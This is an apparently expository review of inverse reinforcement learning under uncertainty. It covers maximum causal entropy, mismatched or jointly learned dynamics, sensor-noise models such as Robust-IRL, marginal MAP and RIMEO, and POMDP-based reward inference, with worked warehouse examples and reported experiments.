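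### Maximum causal entropy

The repair came in 2010 from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Maximum causal entropy IRL still matches the demonstrated features, but it measures only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. The entropy of a whole path has two parts, one from the choices and one from the world's transitions, and a model that maximises the total favours actions with uncertain results. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, but one has a certain result and the other has two equally likely results. Maximising the total entropy sends the demonstrator to the random action two thirds of the time, simply because it opens up two paths. Osa and colleagues call the excess "bonus entropy". (The 2008 approximation avoids this particular error, since its transition probabilities add up to 1 over the two results.)

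Causal entropy is the expected value of

−Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

where each action's probability may depend on the states up to that moment but not on any later one. The learner looks for the policy that makes this as large as possible while matching the demonstrated feature expectations. As in MaxEnt IRL, multipliers θ on the features turn into reward weights, so for a given θ the policy maximises expected reward plus causal entropy.

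Gleave and Toyer solve the whole problem with Lagrange multipliers, but working backwards from the last decision gives the same equations with less algebra. At the last decision, the policy maximises Σ π(a|s) (r(s,a) − ln π(a|s)), where the probabilities must add up to 1. MaxEnt IRL solves the same problem for whole paths, so each action's probability is likewise proportional to exp(r(s,a)). Substituting this back gives the state's maximum value, V(s) = ln Σ exp(r(s,a)).

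One decision earlier, an action earns its own reward and then leads to a state that is worth V(s′). The maximisation is the same as before, with the action's full value Q in place of r:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations, which replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. They correspond to β = 1. Multiplying every reward by β gives the equations for other values.

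Q is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. V is then ln(e^0.4 + e¹) = 1.44, and the probability of gambling is exp(0.4 − 1.44), or 35%. The equations average over the outcomes before taking the exponential, whereas the 2008 approximation takes the exponential first, so the one lucky outcome dominates.

The learner fits the weights as in MaxEnt IRL, but uses the soft Bellman equations instead of the backward pass. In a deterministic task, the method reduces to MaxEnt IRL.

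*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to large populations in which each member responds to the population as a whole, and replaces the discounted sum of rewards with the long-run average reward per step. Some well-known methods for larger problems lack the protection against luck, however. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, which estimates the predicted features from sampled paths, is well founded only if the environment is deterministic. The same restriction applies to many of the key results for adversarial IRL, which trains the reward as part of a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's actions from the learner's.

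### When the sample is unlucky

A short log can cause errors even when the learner's model of chance is correct. In the gamble example, suppose the learner knows everything except the value of the prize. The demonstrator gambles on four of ten trips, and the learner tries to match the average number of prizes per trip.

There is a 66% chance that the log contains no prizes. Only a policy that never gambles has an expected average of zero, so the estimated value of the prize falls without limit. There is a 29% chance that the log contains one prize, an average of 0.1 per trip. Only a policy that gambles on every trip has an expected average that high, so the estimate rises without limit. In the remaining 5% of cases, the log contains two or more prizes, and no policy can match the average.

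The learner can avoid this by ignoring which gambles won. Four gambles with a 0.1 chance each give 0.4 expected prizes over ten trips, or 0.04 per trip. The matching policy gambles 40% of the time, and the estimated prize is 5.9. The estimate is usable, but it is still well above the true value of 4 because ten trips give only a rough idea of how often the demonstrator gambles.

Replacing the sampled outcome with its expectation leaves the average unchanged and removes the variance due to randomness in the environment. For a demonstrator who gambles 35% of the time, the number of prizes on one trip has a variance of 0.034, while the expected number given the demonstrator's choice has a variance of 0.0023. A learner that uses raw counts would therefore need about 15 times as many trips for the same precision.

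In a longer task, an accident also changes which decisions the demonstrator faces next, so correcting one step at a time isn't enough. Ziebart and colleagues sketched an expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure for this problem in a footnote to their 2008 paper. EM alternates between estimating missing information and refitting the model. Here the learner fits the model to the raw averages, runs the fitted policy through the known transition probabilities to get better averages, and fits again. The log-likelihood is no longer convex, so the search may stop at a poor solution.

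Fitting the recorded actions directly is another way to keep luck from affecting the inferred reward. Apart from the starting state, the log-probability of a trajectory is Σ ln π(a|s) + Σ ln T(s′|s,a). The transition terms do not contain the reward weights, so a learner that maximises this likelihood gains nothing by adjusting the weights to explain which gambles won. Gleave and Toyer show that matching features and maximising likelihood lead to the same weights if the transition frequencies in the data match T exactly. They call this a reasonable approximation for large datasets, but ten trips make a small dataset.

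Ziebart and colleagues point out that standard bounds on the error in the feature averages grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, about 340 independent trips are enough to keep all 22 averages within 0.1 of their true values with 95% probability. With 2,200 features, about 570 trips are enough.

### When the learner has the odds wrong

All these corrections depend on T. In the log with 19 wet trips in 100, the true chance that the wheel catches is 10%. If the learner assumes 5%, the estimated advantage of steering for the long aisle drops from 2.20 to 1.76, and if it assumes 15%, the estimate rises to 3.01. At 20% the problem has no solution, because even a worker who always steered for the long aisle would end up in the wet one more than 19 times in 100 on average.

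Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, analyse the case in which the demonstrator's environment has transition probabilities Tᴱ and the learner's has Tᴸ. The learner doesn't know Tᴱ and sees only how often the demonstrator visits each state. Viano and colleagues assume that the reward depends on states alone, because the right action for reaching a state can differ between environments. They give an exact condition for when a matching policy exists, and they bound the reward that the learner loses through the mismatch:

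loss ≤ γ |R|max × d(Tᴸ, Tᴱ) / (1 − γ)²

Here |R|max is the largest absolute reward. The distance d is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any single state and action.

Their three-state example is like a robot whose wheels never catch learning from a worker whose wheels sometimes do. The worker always steers for a good state worth 1 per step, but with probability ε ends up in a bad state worth −1 per step and stays there. The robot matches how often the worker visits each state. Because its own steering never fails, it has to steer into the bad state on purpose with probability ε to do this. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the robot collects a discounted total of 7.2 on average, compared with 9 if it always steered for the good state.

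The bound for this example is 18, the full difference between the best and worst possible results. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight because of this example, which does show that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch. But the actual loss is 1.8, a tenth of the bound, so the formula may greatly overstate the loss when γ is close to 1. A robot that planned with the learned reward, instead of following the matched policy, would avoid the loss here, because the worker still reached the good state more often.

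Their remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent, which takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The learner can match the worker's visits only if its own choices are always right, and the learner loses nothing once the opponent is removed.

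Viano and colleagues compared this method with ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL in four gridworlds and in a task where coloured objects determine the reward. They made movement up to 20% random in the demonstrator's environment and up to 10% random in the learner's. The ordinary method got worse as the demonstrator's noise increased, while the robust one stayed fairly steady and sometimes performed almost as well as a learner that knew the true reward. When the demonstrator's noise was low, the robust method could do slightly worse than the ordinary one, because it guarded against accidents that rarely happened.

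The main comparison uses the best-performing α for each case, which someone with only a log could not identify. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half the estimated distance between the two environments, but this requires a rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics.

### Learning the odds along with the reward

A learner that lacks T can estimate it from the recorded transitions and then fit the reward. This wastes information, because the demonstrator's choices are also evidence about T. A worker who always steers around one spot on the floor probably knows that wheels catch there, even if the log contains no accident. Herman and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, proposed estimating T and the reward together.

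Joint estimation can confuse a large reward with a high probability of receiving it. A demonstrator who chooses a gamble as often as a safe action with a reward of 1 values the gamble at 1, but the prize could be worth 10 with a probability of 0.1 or 4 with a probability of 0.25. Telling these apart requires either the recorded results or an assumption about how well the demonstrator knows the odds.

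Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build that assumption into the prior. They suppose that the demonstrator plans with an internal model P̂ of the environment, which may differ from the real one, and choose the reward and P̂ together to maximise the average of

ln π(a|s) + λ ln P̂(s′|s,a)

over the recorded steps. The number λ expresses how accurate they believe the demonstrator's model to be. With λ near zero, P̂ can be whatever makes the choices look sensible, and Wei and colleagues regard this as roughly Herman's method. With a large λ, P̂ has to fit the recorded transitions.

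A large λ also makes the learner cautious. The fit improves when the demonstrator's actions look better than the learner's alternatives, so wherever the data don't constrain P̂, fitting pushes P̂ towards predicting bad outcomes for the learner. If the worker never entered the warehouse's third aisle, the learned model would tend to predict bad outcomes on its floor.

Wei and colleagues bound the difference in performance between the learner and the demonstrator by

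ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ (C + 1) R_max √(2ε_P) / (1 − γ)²

The term ε_π measures how badly the learned policy predicts the demonstrator's actions. R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The dynamics error, ε_P, is averaged over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits, so it is easier to keep small than Viano's worst case over all states and actions. But Wei and colleagues have to assume that the learner visits any state and action at most C times as often as the demonstrator does. The second term is proportional to the square root of ε_π, so halving that term requires a fourfold reduction in ε_π.

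They illustrated the effect of λ with 100 demonstrations on a five-by-five grid that had all its reward in one corner. The true value for that corner was scaled to 1, and the estimate was 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. Estimating the dynamics first and the reward afterwards gave 0.36. At the lowest λ, the learned model also allowed many diagonal moves that the grid forbids, and these tended to point towards the goal. Joint estimation without an accuracy requirement therefore did worse than the simple two-stage method, which supports using the prior. The grid was deterministic, so the experiment concerns ignorance of the rules more than chance.

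Wei and colleagues tested the two versions of their method on simulated walking and running robots, with ten expert demonstrations per task. At least one version did best in most of the nine settings. In one setting, a two-stage method with a penalty for uncertain predictions clearly beat both versions. The data there covered little of the expert's route, and Wei and colleagues suspect that worst-case training was too conservative. They leave suboptimal and biased human demonstrators to future work.

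### Noise between the command and the movement

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the only randomness is Gaussian noise added to the demonstrator's commands, and that the system responds deterministically to the noisy command. Their method, RHIRL, learns a cost (a reward with the sign reversed), which it assumes is the sum of one part that depends on the state and another that grows with the square of the command. From each point in a demonstration, it plans a short distance ahead, compares the result with what the demonstrator did over the same stretch, and adjusts the state cost. Xu and colleagues prove that if the mismatch at each step stays below a fixed level, the total error grows only linearly with the length of the task.

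Xu and colleagues ran two noise tests on six simulated control tasks, with trained policies as the experts. In one test, noise disturbed the experts during the demonstrations. In the other, the demonstrations came from a noise-free system, and a planner then had to use the learned cost under noise. The table compares RHIRL with f-IRL on three walking and hopping robots at the highest noise level. f-IRL matches the distribution of visited states and was the strongest competitor overall.

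| Task | Expert's score without noise | Expert's score with noise | Noisy demonstrations: share of the noisy expert's score (RHIRL / f-IRL) | Clean demonstrations: share of the noise-free expert's score (RHIRL / f-IRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,222 | 2,888 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| Walker2d | 4,999 | 3,624 | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Ant | 5,759 | 253 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.08 |

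RHIRL performed much better than f-IRL with noisy demonstrations. On Ant, however, scores measured as a share of the expert's overstate how well both methods did, because noise had reduced the expert's own score to 4% of normal.

In the test with clean demonstrations, much of the apparent decline comes from the task rather than the learned cost. On Walker2d, a share of 0.69 amounts to about 3,450 points, close to the expert's score under the same noise. On Ant, 0.15 amounts to about 860 points, more than three times the expert's score under noise, because the planner could adapt to the noise. On Hopper, RHIRL scored about 700 points less than the expert did under noise, probably because of the learned cost. Xu and colleagues warn that a cost learned in a perfect system can't reflect the long-term consequences of an action in a noisy one.

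None of the six tasks had random dynamics, so neither test covers accidents such as the cart's wheel catching in a floor joint after the cart has responded correctly to the handle. Xu and colleagues derive an extension for such accidents that averages the cost over simulated outcomes. It may need more samples, and they did not test it.

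## Noise in the sensors that record the demonstration

A faulty position tag can record the cart in the wet aisle when it isn't there, whereas a wheel that catches in a floor joint actually sends it there. Suppose the worker takes the long aisle on 90% of trips and the tag confuses the two aisles on 20%. The log then correctly shows the long aisle on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of trips and wrongly shows it on another 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, for a total of 74%. MaxEnt IRL therefore estimates the long aisle's advantage at ln(74/26) = 1.05 instead of ln(90/10) = 2.20. The method has no term for sensor error, so it treats the tag's mistakes as evidence of a weaker preference.

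Recording more trips doesn't help, because the share in the log settles at 74% instead of 90%. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) describes the same problem in inverse optimal control, the engineering counterpart of IRL. One method in that field picks the cost function under which the recorded trajectory comes closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. When the recordings are noisy, its estimates are inconsistent, meaning they may not approach the true cost function however much data the learner collects.

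The tag also limits how strong a preference the learner can infer. Even if the worker never entered the wet aisle, the log would place them there on 20% of trips, so the estimate can't exceed ln 4 = 1.39. True advantages of 2.20 and 4.40 are estimated as 1.05 and 1.34, so a mistake that is twice as bad looks only 28% worse. An unknown β is less harmful because it doesn't change the ratios between advantages.

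Errors in the recorded circumstances can reverse the preference that a learner infers. Suppose a worker chooses between a long aisle and a short one whose floor is sometimes wet. The worker takes the long aisle on 90% of trips when the floor is wet and the short one on 90% of trips when it is dry. The log records the aisle correctly, but the moisture sensor is wrong 20% of the time. If the floor is wet on half of all trips, the worker takes the long aisle on 74% of the trips flagged as wet. If the floor is wet on only one trip in ten, most of the flags are false alarms, and the worker takes the long aisle on just 35% of the flagged trips. Because the worker takes the short aisle on the other 65%, a learner that treats the flags as correct concludes that the worker prefers a wet floor.

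*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a problem of this kind, in which an expert responds to something the recording captures only through a noisy measurement, such as the friction between tyre and road. It aims to learn the expert's policy rather than a reward. It also allows for changes in the sensor's calibration between training and use, which would invalidate any correction based on the old error rate.

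### The observation model

An observation model, P(o|s,a), gives the probability that the sensors report o when the demonstrator was in state s and took action a. The position tag's report is correct with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2, whichever aisle the cart is in. The model describes only the recording, not errors in the worker's own eyesight.

If e is the tag's error rate and p is the true share of long trips, the recorded share is q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). Solving for p gives

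p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

and (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, as it should. The correction removes the bias but magnifies the sampling error, so the learner needs about six times as many trips to estimate p as precisely as it could with a perfect tag. Ten trips are too few. About half of all ten-trip logs would show the long aisle eight times or more, and the formula then gives a p of 1 or higher, which implies an infinitely strong preference unless a prior or a penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite.

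Continuous measurements are easier to correct. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) assumes several recordings of one optimal trajectory, each with zero-mean Gaussian noise that is independent across time steps. Averaging the recordings tends to cancel these errors. It doesn't cancel the tag's errors, because when the cart is in the long aisle, any error places it in the short one.

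### Why cleaning each reading separately isn't enough

Suppose the tag reports its position three times on each trip, near the start, middle and end of the aisle, and the readings are long, short, long. A learner could replace each reading with the position that makes that reading most probable. Because the tag is right more often than not, this leaves the readings unchanged, and the reconstructed path takes the cart through the racks twice.

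A learner that knows the layout considers only two paths. The probability of these readings is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 if the worker took the long aisle and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 if the worker took the short aisle, so the long aisle is four times as likely. If the learner also knows that this worker takes the long aisle on nine trips in ten, the odds rise to 36 to 1.

Choosing the most probable path for every trip can still mislead. With a single reading per trip, a report of the short aisle comes from a cart in the long one 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26). A learner that replaced every such report with the likelier explanation would conclude that the worker never goes through the wet aisle. It gets the right answer if it keeps both explanations and weights them by their probabilities:

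0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.90

Here 0.973 is the probability that a report of the long aisle is correct. But both weights depend on how often the worker takes the long aisle, which the learner is trying to find out.

### Expectation-maximisation over hidden paths

EM solves this circular problem by starting with a guess. If the learner first assumes that the worker picks each aisle half the time, the two weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected share of long trips is 64%. The learner fits the reward to that share and recomputes the weights, which raises the share to 73%. Repeating these steps gives 78%, then 82%, and the share eventually settles at 90%.

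Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, derived the method for MaxEnt IRL, originally for demonstrations that were partly out of view. The learner replaces the demonstrated feature averages with their expected values, given what it has observed. The exact solution has no closed form, so Bogert uses an earlier approximation that keeps the usual exponential form for the probability of a complete path. He proves that under this assumption, the reward that maximises the likelihood of the incomplete data also maximises the entropy subject to the expected features. The search can stop at a poor solution, so he recommends several restarts and keeps the result with the highest entropy.

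One of his experiments shows how a noisy measurement can help infer an unrecorded action. A person sorted 24 balls by colour, gripping the soft clay ones gently and the hard ones normally. The recording included the duration of each movement but not the grip force. Gentle grips took slightly longer on average, but the two ranges overlapped considerably. Labelling each grip by its duration could therefore have produced wrong demonstrations, so the learner weighed both possibilities. A robot arm that used the learned reward damaged no balls and dropped one.

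### Robust-IRL

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) extended this approach to recordings in which any reading may be wrong. An earlier method, which Arora and Doshi list as hidden variable inverse optimal control, allowed noisy observations of the demonstrator's state, and Robust-IRL also allows noisy observations of the demonstrator's actions.

In the main test, one robot patrols a hallway, and a second must learn its route in order to slip past unseen. The patroller isn't a willing teacher, but it doesn't try to mislead anyone, so the errors come from the recording. The learner hides in a room, where it can rarely see the patroller but can hear it move. Loudness falls with the square of the distance. A single reading says something about the patroller's position but nothing about its direction, so Shahryari and Doshi fit a curve to the loudness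 over each step:

f(t) = k / (at² + bt + c)

The denominator is quadratic because the squared distance to a robot moving at constant velocity is a quadratic function of time. The fitted parameters are the observation o for that step, and the curve also fills in moments when the microphone supplied no sample.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Choose random reward weights and compute the corresponding policy.
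2. In the E-step, give each possible path a probability proportional to P(readings | path) × P(path). The first factor multiplies the observation model over the steps. The second multiplies the transition probabilities and the current policy. Average the features over the paths with these probabilities.
3. In the M-step, use MaxEnt IRL to find the reward weights that match these averages, and compute the new policy.
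4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the feature averages stop changing.

There are too many paths to list. With 124 states and four actions, for example, ten hidden steps allow about 10²⁷ combinations of states and actions. Robust-IRL therefore draws a sample of paths by Gibbs sampling, which starts with one complete path and redraws a single hidden state or action at a time. The probability of a new value for the state at time t is proportional to

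T(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · P(oₜ|sₜ,aₜ)

so the sampler has to look only at the neighbouring steps and the current reading.

A sampler that changes one step at a time can get stuck. If it starts with the cart in the long aisle at all three readings, it can't move a single position to the short aisle, because the cart can't cross the racks. It therefore never reaches the equally legitimate path through the short aisle. Bogert also tested blocked Gibbs sampling, which redraws several variables together.

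Shahryari and Doshi compared Robust-IRL with a learner that picks the most probable state and action for each reading separately and then applies ordinary IRL. In simulations of the patrol and of a drone guarding a corridor, Robust-IRL's policies lost less reward as the noise increased. In ten runs of each method on physical robots, Robust-IRL got past the patroller seven times and the reading-by-reading method four times. A robot that set off at a random time succeeded once.

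Ten runs per method are enough to show that Robust-IRL beats random timing, but not that it beats the simpler method. If Robust-IRL and the simpler method were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of at least three successes in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). Robust-IRL may also do better with more time. It takes longer to compute than the simpler method, and the robots' batteries limited each run to 30 minutes for observing, learning and reaching the goal.

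### Marginal MAP Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL can include the observation model in the likelihood. In the three-hypothesis example, the faulty tag changes the probability that a trip is logged as long from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under the three hypotheses to 0.74, 0.5 and 0.26. If the log contains nine long trips and one short one, the posterior probability that the worker prefers the long aisle is 94.6%, compared with 97.5% for a perfect tag.

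Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, do this for whole trajectories, some of which have gaps. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the single most probable reward function given the data and the prior. "Marginal" means that the method sums over everything it can't see:

P(visible readings | R) = Σ P(s₁) Π π(aₜ|sₜ,R) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · P(oₜ|sₜ,aₜ)

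The likelihood sums over all possible true paths and all readings the sensors might have produced during the gaps. The method uses gradient ascent to maximize this likelihood times the prior, so it doesn't alternate between two steps as EM does.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (2019) notes that EM is slow when there are many gaps in a recording, because it has to sample paths across every one. Suresh and Doshi reduce the work by searching forward from the last reading before a gap and backward from the first reading after it. They keep only the possibilities that both searches reach.

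They first tested the method on a four-by-four grid, where a drone watches a fugitive who heads for a goal and avoids two squares. With ten trajectories, 30% noise and four hidden steps per trajectory, the learned rewards were −0.72 and −0.84 for the two squares and 0.69 for the goal. The true values were −0.5, −1 and 0.1. The signs and the order are right, but the worse square should matter ten times as much as the goal, and in the learned reward it matters only about 1.2 times as much. This error could mislead a planner in a new layout.

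In the main experiment, a robot arm learned from 12 recordings of a person sorting onions, with an average of four hidden steps out of 135. Suresh and Doshi estimated that the vision system misjudged blemishes and positions about 30% of the time. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each of two learned policies. One policy came from marginal MAP, and the other came from an EM method to which they had added the same observation model.

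With the marginal MAP policy, 23 of the 25 onions that the arm put in the discard bin were blemished, a precision of 92%. With the EM policy, 16 of 26 were blemished, a precision of 61.5%. Chance alone would produce a gap in precision this large only about 2% of the time. Recall, the share of blemished onions that reached the bin, was 76.7% (23 of 30) with marginal MAP and 64% (16 of 25) with EM. Marginal MAP was also more than ten times faster on this task, though EM had been slightly faster on the grid.

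Both methods used the observation model, so the experiment compares two ways of inferring the hidden path and provides little evidence about the value of modelling sensor noise. The grid tests provide more direct evidence. In those tests, a version of Bayesian IRL that ignored both noise and gaps did worst, and its losses grew most as the recordings deteriorated.

### Learning the observation model too

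Robust-IRL and marginal MAP both need someone to supply the error rates. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2022), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, aim to estimate them as well. In their example, a person discards a blemished onion but the robot's camera misses the blemish, so the person seems to be throwing away a good onion. Their method, RIMEO, learns how reliable the camera is and then runs Robust-IRL with that estimate. It builds on *I2RL* (2021), in which the same researchers divided IRL into sessions so that a robot could keep learning as new demonstrations arrived.

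A complete observation model would be very large. The onion task has 22 states and five actions, or 110 combinations, and each could be mistaken for any of the other 109. RIMEO replaces these 11,990 error rates with eight, one for each yes-or-no feature of a reading, such as whether the onion is blemished. It assumes that errors in different features are independent, so the probability of a whole reading is a product:

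P(reading | truth) ≈ Π (probability that a feature is right) × Π (probability that a feature is wrong)

The first product covers the features that match the truth, and the second covers those that don't. If the camera misreads each of two features 20% of the time, RIMEO predicts both errors together on 4% of readings. If bad lighting causes both errors, they could occur together on up to 20%. Arora and colleagues checked the onion features and found an average correlation of only 0.03.

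The error rates come from the vision software, which gives every label a confidence score. RIMEO averages these scores and looks for feature probabilities whose products match the averages. Several combinations may fit. An average score of 0.64, for example, could mean that two features are each right 80% of the time, or that one is always right and the other is right 64% of the time. RIMEO picks the combination with the highest entropy, which here is 80% for both, unless other readings that share one of the features rule it out.

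This procedure needs no record of what really happened, but its scores must match how often the readings are right. Suppose the position tag also reported scores, was wrong 20% of the time, and produced a log with 74% long trips. If the average score is 95%, the learner assumes a 5% error rate and estimates the long aisle's advantage at 1.19 instead of 2.20. If the average score is 75%, the estimate is 3.89, and at 74% or below it has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues prove that RIMEO's error shrinks as data accumulate, but the proof assumes that the estimated observation model approaches the true one. This assumption would fail if the software were overconfident, and more demonstrations wouldn't correct the problem.

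Arora and colleagues compared RIMEO with three other methods. A frequency-based baseline estimates the error rates by treating the readings as correct. The other two, maximum likelihood IRL and adversarial IRL, have no observation model. After training on videos of a person sorting onions, a simulated robot arm sorted 24 onions, half of them blemished.

| Method | Blemished onions in the bin | Good onions in the bin | Precision | Recall |
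|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 0 | 100% | 58.33% |
| RIMEO | 8 | 1 | 88.89% | 66.67% |
| Frequency-based baseline | 8 | 3 | 72.73% | 66.67% |
| Maximum likelihood IRL | 7 | 3 | 70.00% | 58.33% |
| Adversarial IRL | 5 | 4 | 55.56% | 41.67% |

The difference between RIMEO and the frequency-based baseline is two good onions. The robot relied on a vision system while sorting, so some of the mistakes may come from its camera and not from the learned reward. Stronger evidence for RIMEO is that its policy chose the expert's action in 96% of states, compared with about 70% for the frequency-based baseline and at most 48% for adversarial IRL. RIMEO also did best in a simulated patrol task where Arora and colleagues added 30% noise to two features.

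Arora and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the observation model, using simulated data with known error rates. RIMEO's estimate was closer to the truth than the baseline's in every session, but it stopped improving after about six sessions, before it became exact. They suggest that the independence assumption may be partly responsible.

Some sensor readings don't come from the demonstrator. For example, a mirror or a patch of similar colour can produce a false sighting. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) addresses such cases with a method that, as Arora and colleagues describe it, samples the possible source of each observation and places a prior over the observation models.

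### Estimating the error rate without knowing the truth

The simplest way to measure the tag's error rate is to park the cart in a known aisle and check the tag's reading, but the learner needs a good deal of data. After 100 tests, an estimated error rate of 20% still has a standard error of four percentage points. The learner would estimate the long aisle's advantage at 1.76 if it assumed an error rate of 16%, and at 3.22 if it assumed 24%.

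Without a test of the tag, one reading per trip isn't enough to tell how often the worker takes the long aisle. A recorded share of 74% fits equally well with a worker who takes it 90% of the time and a tag that errs 20% of the time, a worker who takes it 74% of the time and a perfect tag, or a worker who always takes it and a tag that errs 26% of the time. No amount of data from this layout would separate these explanations.

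Repeated readings of the same trip can reveal the tag's error rate, e. If the tag reports twice and its errors are independent, the two reports disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 32% means that e is 20% or 80%, and knowing that the tag is right more often than not rules out 80%. If the error rate differs between aisles and between readings, the learner needs three reports per trip. These provide seven independent frequencies, which matches the seven unknowns (two error rates for each reading and the worker's share of long trips). The errors must still be independent. If a metal rack blocks the signal for a whole trip, all three reports will agree on the wrong aisle, and the tag will look more accurate than it is.

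A cooperative worker can also help estimate the tag's error rate by choosing between two dry aisles of 20 and 300 metres. The worker would almost never take the longer aisle, so nearly all the trips logged there are misreadings. The resulting error rate is valid for the original aisles only if the tag performs equally well in both layouts. The worker must also be paying attention, because a trip down the longer aisle by mistake would look the same in the log as a misreading.

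Known outcomes can replace known positions. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use them in a problem that resembles IRL but has no demonstrator. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. The agent must learn the diagram from its own trials, even though its event detectors make mistakes. After each trial it knows for certain whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time. An IRL learner can only assume that the demonstrator usually does well, which is weaker evidence about any single demonstration.

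Parac and colleagues show that even a good detector can be unreliable when the event is rare. In their example, two of the 108 squares on a grid have a coffee machine, and the detector is right 99% of the time whether or not a machine is present. When it reports a machine, the probability that one is there is only 65%. Their method, Prob-IRM, therefore keeps a probability for each stage of the task instead of deciding whether each event occurred. They also tested a fixed cut-off in place of this approach, with each detection 80% certain. A cut-off of 0.7 worked, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned nothing.

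In most tests, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent given a correct, handwritten diagram. A similar learner that treated the detector's reports as correct did well on all but one task without noise, but much worse with noise. When detections were 80% certain, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, but it began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of error-free records. If a detector has an 80% chance of catching each of five events, only about a third of successful trials leave a complete record.

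## Noise in the demonstrator's own senses and movements

Unlike errors in a position tag, errors in a worker's sight and movement affect what the worker does. People who know that they judge distances poorly or steer unevenly can allow for it. A learner that assumes their senses and movements are perfect may interpret these precautions as mistakes or strong preferences.

### Why a wide margin can be the best choice

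Suppose a puddle covers part of an aisle, and the worker steers around it. Swerving with a loaded cart costs 1 point per metre of clearance, and getting a wheel wet costs 2 points. The worker aims to clear the edge by m metres, but errors in judging the edge and in steering shift the cart by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The expected cost is

m + 2 × P(error > m)

When σ is 20 cm, the best clearance is 33 cm, and a wheel still gets wet on about 5% of trips. A worker with sharper eyes and steadier hands, whose σ is 10 cm, should leave only 20 cm.

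Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives the penalty r for a wet wheel that makes a given clearance optimal:

r = σ√(2π) × exp(m² / 2σ²)

A learner that is given a clearance of 33 cm and the correct σ of 20 cm recovers the true penalty of 2. If it assumes that σ is 10 cm, it infers a penalty of about 60. At 0.1 points per metre walked, a robot with that penalty would walk 600 extra metres to avoid a wet floor, while the worker would walk only 20. If the learner assumes no error, no penalty for wet wheels can explain the clearance, because one centimetre would be enough to keep them dry. It then has to infer that the worker dislikes being near water.

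### Acting on a belief

The usual model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The demonstrator doesn't see the state s directly, but receives an observation z whose probability, O(z|s′,a), depends on the new state and the action just taken. From the observations so far, the demonstrator forms a belief b(s), which gives each possible state a probability. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

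b′(s′) ∝ O(z|s′,a) × Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The policy then depends on the belief instead of the true state. This makes IRL harder, because a log usually contains the worker's actions but not the worker's beliefs.

Choi and Kim's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011) extended the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng to POMDPs. One of their test problems has two doors, with a reward of 10 behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 97%, and the expected value rises to 6.7. The best policy is to keep listening until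 one side has produced two more sounds than the other. A learner that assumes the expert knows where the tiger is would have to infer, wrongly, that the expert finds listening rewarding.

Choi and Kim first consider a learner that has the expert's complete policy, written as a diagram that gives an action at each node and the next node for each observation. The learned reward must make this policy at least as good as the alternatives at every belief the expert reaches. In a navigation task where the agent must visit a priest to find out which of two squares is heaven, simple one-step changes to the policy produce about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ alternatives. A theorem from POMDP planning allowed Choi and Kim to change the response to only one observation at a time, which left 3,260 alternatives. The computation took about six seconds.

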